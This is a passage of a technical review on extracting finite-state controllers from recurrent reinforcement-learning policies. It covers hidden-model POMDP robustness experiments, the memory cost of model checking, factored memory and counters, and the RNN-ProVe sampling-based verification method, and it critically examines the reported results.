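A policy may need more memory if it has to work in many environments without knowing which one it is in. A hidden-model POMDP describes this problem. It is a finite family of POMDPs that share their states, initial state, actions and observations, but each member i has its own transition function Tᵢ and reward function Rᵢ. If Vᵢ is a controller's value in member i, the controller's robust value is

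minᵢ Vᵢ,

which is its value in the environment where it does worst. A controller that earns 10 in 11,999 environments and nothing in one more has a robust value of 0.

A controller may need to choose randomly here. Suppose a treasure is behind the left door in one environment and the right door in another, and the agent can open only one door. A controller that always opens the left door has a robust value of 0, while one that tosses a fair coin succeeds half the time in both environments.

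The agent's memory now has two uses. It keeps track of the situation within the environment, and it can collect evidence about which environment this is. Hudák and colleagues argue that the network's hidden states can therefore be much more complex than in a single POMDP, which makes extraction harder. To find robust controllers, they repeat four steps for an hour:

1. Train the recurrent network on a small set of environments.
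2. Extract a controller from it, with either Alergia or the Gumbel-softmax surrogate.
3. Use PAYNT to find the environment in which this controller has the lowest value.
4. Add that environment to the training set.

They compared the results with RFPG, an earlier program by Galesloot and colleagues that improves a controller directly by gradient ascent on the model. The table gives robust values, which are success probabilities for the drone, and higher is better. Each value is the mean of the middle half of ten runs, and the number in brackets is the average number of nodes that the controllers can reach.

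| Family | States | Environments | RFPG | Alergia (nodes) | Surrogate (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 (7.7) | 294.68 (2.8) |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 (2.5) | −218.29 (2.9) |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 (4.3) | 3.78 (3.0) |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 (6.6) | −163.15 (3.0) |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 (7.5) | 0.59 (10.0) |
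| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 (4.4) | −170.53 (8.8) |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 (10.1) | −86.86 (5.2) |

RFPG did best on the two smallest families. On "network" and the three largest families, both kinds of extracted controller did significantly better than RFPG. These large differences are not evidence about memory, because Hudák and colleagues had to restrict RFPG to a single node on the drone and moving-obstacle families, where calculating gradients through the entire state space was too slow otherwise.

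The number of nodes is also a poor guide to controller quality when comparing extraction methods. On moving_obstacles, Alergia's controllers had about twice as many nodes as the surrogate's and did much worse. Hudák and colleagues found that the surrogate clearly benefited on this family from keeping what it had learned in earlier rounds, whereas Alergia starts from scratch each round.

The best evidence of a real need for memory comes from avoid-large, where the gap between the network and the extracted controllers widened as the network improved during training. This gap is hard to interpret by itself because Hudák and colleagues measured the network's value only in its training environments, while a controller's robust value covers all 7,056 environments. The controllers could also have been poor copies of the network because of inadequate recordings or inadequate training of the surrogate.

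To find the cause of the loss, Hudák and colleagues trained the same surrogate with continuous memory. In the training environments, this version matched the original network. The recordings therefore contained enough information to copy the policy, and the surrogate could learn it. The researchers conclude that the limit on memory caused the loss.

This control does not show how many nodes would be enough, because the limit was ten on the three largest families and three on the others, and the paper reports no results for higher limits. It also does not show that every good policy for avoid-large needs a lot of memory, since a simpler policy might achieve the same value. The best of the ten surrogate controllers had a robust value of −141.63, compared with a typical −170.53, so controllers limited to ten nodes can do much better than they usually did.

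### Atari games with randomness

Danesh and colleagues also tried their method on stochastic versions of Atari games. Episodes shared some discrete states, but most states occurred in only one episode. They describe this as preliminary experience and give no counts or scores.

They suggest two explanations. The method may be inadequate, for example because the discretisation gives different codes to hidden states that serve the same purpose. Alternatively, the machines may accurately reflect how the policies work. A policy could have stored many action patterns, which it follows largely regardless of what happens, and respond to a new situation by switching to the most similar stored pattern. In that case, the solution would be to train the network better rather than to improve the extraction method.

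The results for deterministic games make the first explanation plausible. One of the Boxing machines had 1,274 states, 1,270 observation symbols and no decision points, so almost every state seems to have had its own symbol. With such a fine discretisation, a different second episode would probably produce mostly new states, even if the policy behaved simply.

More episodes would show whether the set of states is large or practically unlimited. If two episodes visit 1,000 states each and share 100 of them, a rough estimate of the total is 1,000 × 1,000 / 100 = 10,000. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The true total is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that all states are equally likely to occur. If the estimate kept rising with more episodes, the discretised policy would have no manageable finite description.

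A large number of states would not by itself show why the controller has so many. Merging states that behave alike and comparing scores on new random episodes would help to explain it. If a much smaller machine scored as well, most of the states would be unnecessary. If every smaller machine scored much worse, either the policy or the game would require many memory states, and extracting machines from several different networks could help to determine which.

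### What extra nodes cost

The Markov chain that a model checker analyses has up to one state for each pair of world state and memory node. Carr and colleagues give figures for Navigation(5), where an agent has to avoid obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid. The problem has 2,725 states, and the chain for a controller with eight nodes has 133,413. An earlier paper by Carr and colleagues adds the sizes in between and the time for the whole procedure, including training:

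| Nodes | States in the chain | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,725 | 34 |
| 2 | 33,357 | 115 |
| 4 | 66,709 | 160 |
| 8 | 133,413 | 251 |

Starting from two nodes, doubling the number of nodes doubles the size of the chain. But eight nodes should give at most 8 × 2,725 = 21,800 pairs, about a sixth of the reported number, and neither paper explains the difference. The chain may also have had to store information about past observations to apply these controllers' handwritten memory rules.

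The sixfold rise in verification time that Hudák and colleagues saw with Alergia is another example of this cost.

These computing requirements are manageable for a controller with a few nodes, but not for one that must remember many independent bits. The 30 × 30 Navigation grid has about four million states. A controller that remembered ten bits could produce more than four billion pairs of grid and memory states. Storing one eight-byte number for each pair would take 33 gigabytes, well above Carr and colleagues' memory limit of 12 gigabytes.

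Hidden-model problems multiply the computation again, because the controller has a different chain in each environment. On avoid-large, a ten-node controller could have 45,000 × 10 × 7,056 pairs, or about 3.2 billion. PAYNT makes the search practical by ruling out groups of environments together instead of checking each one separately.

The controller's table also grows. If memory updates are random, each row needs a probability for every possible next node, so the number of entries grows with the square of the number of nodes. The ten signs and ten junctions give 30 different observations, so a table with 1,024 nodes would have about 31 million probabilities. A deterministic controller needs only one next node per row, or about 31,000 entries.

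### Accepting a small loss

The simplest response is to set a limit on how much value can be lost and look for the smallest controller that stays within it. With a model of the environment, one can calculate the value exactly after each change to the controller. This approach works well when a few distinctions matter much more than the rest, as with the clipped counter for the unreliable signs. It fails for the ten signs, which are all equally important, because halving the number of nodes also halves the best possible chance of success.

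Functional pruning applies the same idea using simulated scores instead of a model. In Lunar Lander, it removed only 39 of 1,426 states from one machine, and the score still fell by about 5%. The task may need fewer states than this, because the procedure removes one branch at a time and can miss a simpler machine that would require several changes at once.

### Factored memory and counters

Another response is to keep all the information but describe it more compactly. The extraction methods discussed so far produce a flat list of nodes. A controller with factored memory would instead have several small variables, each with its own update rule. For the ten signs, it would have ten two-valued variables. Sign i would set only variable i, which the agent would read at junction i. The controller could then be described by ten copies of one short rule instead of a table with about 31,000 rows.

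Factoring makes the controller easier to read, but the chain still has as many reachable pairs. Some model checkers can exploit the structure by storing large sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing each state. How much this helps depends on the problem, because the diagrams can become very large.

Each code in a quantised bottleneck network consists of separate three-valued units, so it resembles factored memory. However, training does not encourage a unit to represent one meaningful fact or to change independently of the others. The next value of each unit could depend on all the current values, which would make the update rules as complicated as the flat table. A useful factored method would probably have to reward simple update rules during training.

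A counter is useful for tasks such as walking back from a junction to an unmarked starting cell. The agent adds one for each step out, subtracts one for each step back, and stops at zero. The same rules work for a corridor of any length, while a flat controller needs a separate node for every possible distance.

Verification becomes harder if the counter has no upper limit, because the chain is then infinite. A controller with two unlimited counters that it can test for zero can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in general whether it will reach its goal. If the model limits the length of the corridor, the chain is finite and ordinary model checking works.

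### Training on the worst environments

When a controller does badly because the data lack important situations, the remedy is to collect data from those situations. Hudák and colleagues do this by adding the worst environment for each extracted controller to the training set. The newest environment receives about 60% of the 256 parallel simulations, and each older one receives 40% as many as the next newer one. Training therefore concentrates on the latest weakness, and the network may forget how to handle environments from many rounds earlier.

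On drone-2-6-1, Hudák and colleagues compared adding the worst environments with adding random ones. Random selection made training unstable and left a very large gap between the network's value in its training environments and the controller's robust value. Choosing the worst environments made training more stable, narrowed the gap and produced a much better controller. With 3,200 environments, a random choice can easily miss the few that cause failures.

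This method does not reduce the memory a policy needs. It may increase it, because the network has to learn to cope with more varied environments. That makes it less surprising that the controllers fell behind on avoid-large, even though the training method there also selected the worst environments.

### Verifying the network without extraction

If no small controller is good enough, one can try to check the network itself. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proposes a method for this called RNN-ProVe. For a given state of the world, it estimates the share of possible hidden states from which the policy would choose an undesired action, such as moving towards an obstacle.

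The difficulty is that most vectors in the hidden-state space never occur. A policy might react badly to a combination of numbers that no history can produce, and this would not matter in practice. The method deals with this problem in three steps:

1. During the policy's training, record which hidden states occur in which states of the world.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether a hidden state is feasible in a given state of the world.
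3. Draw random hidden states, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how often the policy chooses an undesired action from them.

Computing the exact volume of feasible hidden states that lead to violations is impractical. Marzari and Marchesini prove that this problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

Their guarantee instead combines three sources of error: the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement, and the uncertainty from drawing a limited sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a proportion to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of a larger error, takes

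ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. Suppose the classifier has a measured error rate of 1%, and each of the other two errors may be up to 2%. The total error is then at most 5%. For 99.9% confidence overall, δ is 0.0005 for each estimate, so each needs about 10,400 samples.

Marzari and Marchesini tested the method on grid navigation and on a task in which two agents have to push a box together. For navigation, they compared it with a slower method that uses the same classifier but calculates bounds on the network's output instead of sampling. The table shows the estimated share of violations, with the error margin at 99% confidence:

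| Task | GRU units | RNN-ProVe | Slower method | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.42% ± 1.00 | 1.43% | 23.87% |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 13.01% | 21.24% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 0.79% ± 2.61 | timed out | 4.94% |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | 1.18% ± 1.76 | not tested | not tested |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | 1.73% ± 2.12 | not tested | not tested |

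The classifier matters, because sampling without it greatly overestimated the violations. On the smallest grid, the slower method gave almost the same result with an exact feasibility test (1.44%) as with the classifier. Sampling took less than a tenth of a second in every case, while the slower method took almost four minutes on the smallest grid and more than 17 minutes on the next. The sampling times cannot include training the classifier.

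In the last three rows, the error margin is larger than the estimate. The 16 × 16 result, for example, is consistent with any violation rate from 0 to 3.4%. Reducing the sampling error to 0.01% at the confidence level of the worked example would take more than 400 million accepted samples. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare violations.

The margins may also be too narrow. The theorem concerns violations as a share of the entire hidden-state space, but the reported percentages are shares of the hidden states that the classifier accepted. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepted about 12.7% of the candidates and had an error rate of 1.64%. If it had the same error rate on the candidates, and every error was the rejection of a feasible hidden state that led to a violation, the true share of violations would be about 12%. This is an extreme case,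 but the close agreement with the slower method on the 8 × 8 grid does not rule it out, because both methods used the same classifier.

A share of hidden states also differs from a probability of failure, because a hidden state that occurs once in a million episodes can count as much as one that occurs in every episode. The 13% on the 8 × 8 grid indicates how sensitive the policy's choices are to its history, including histories that are rare in normal use, not how often the agent crashes. Model checking gives the probability of failure per episode, but only for an extracted controller.

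Marzari and Marchesini's criticism of extraction is too general. They say extraction is restricted to small networks because it relies on discretisation methods that require exponentially more computation as the dimension of the hidden state grows. But only the codes that occur become nodes, and the analyst chooses the number of code units separately from the size of the network. Hudák and colleagues extracted useful three-node controllers from LSTMs with 32 units, as many as the largest network Marzari and Marchesini tested. The criticism is justified for policies that keep many independent facts in memory, because any flat controller that preserves them all needs exponentially many nodes.
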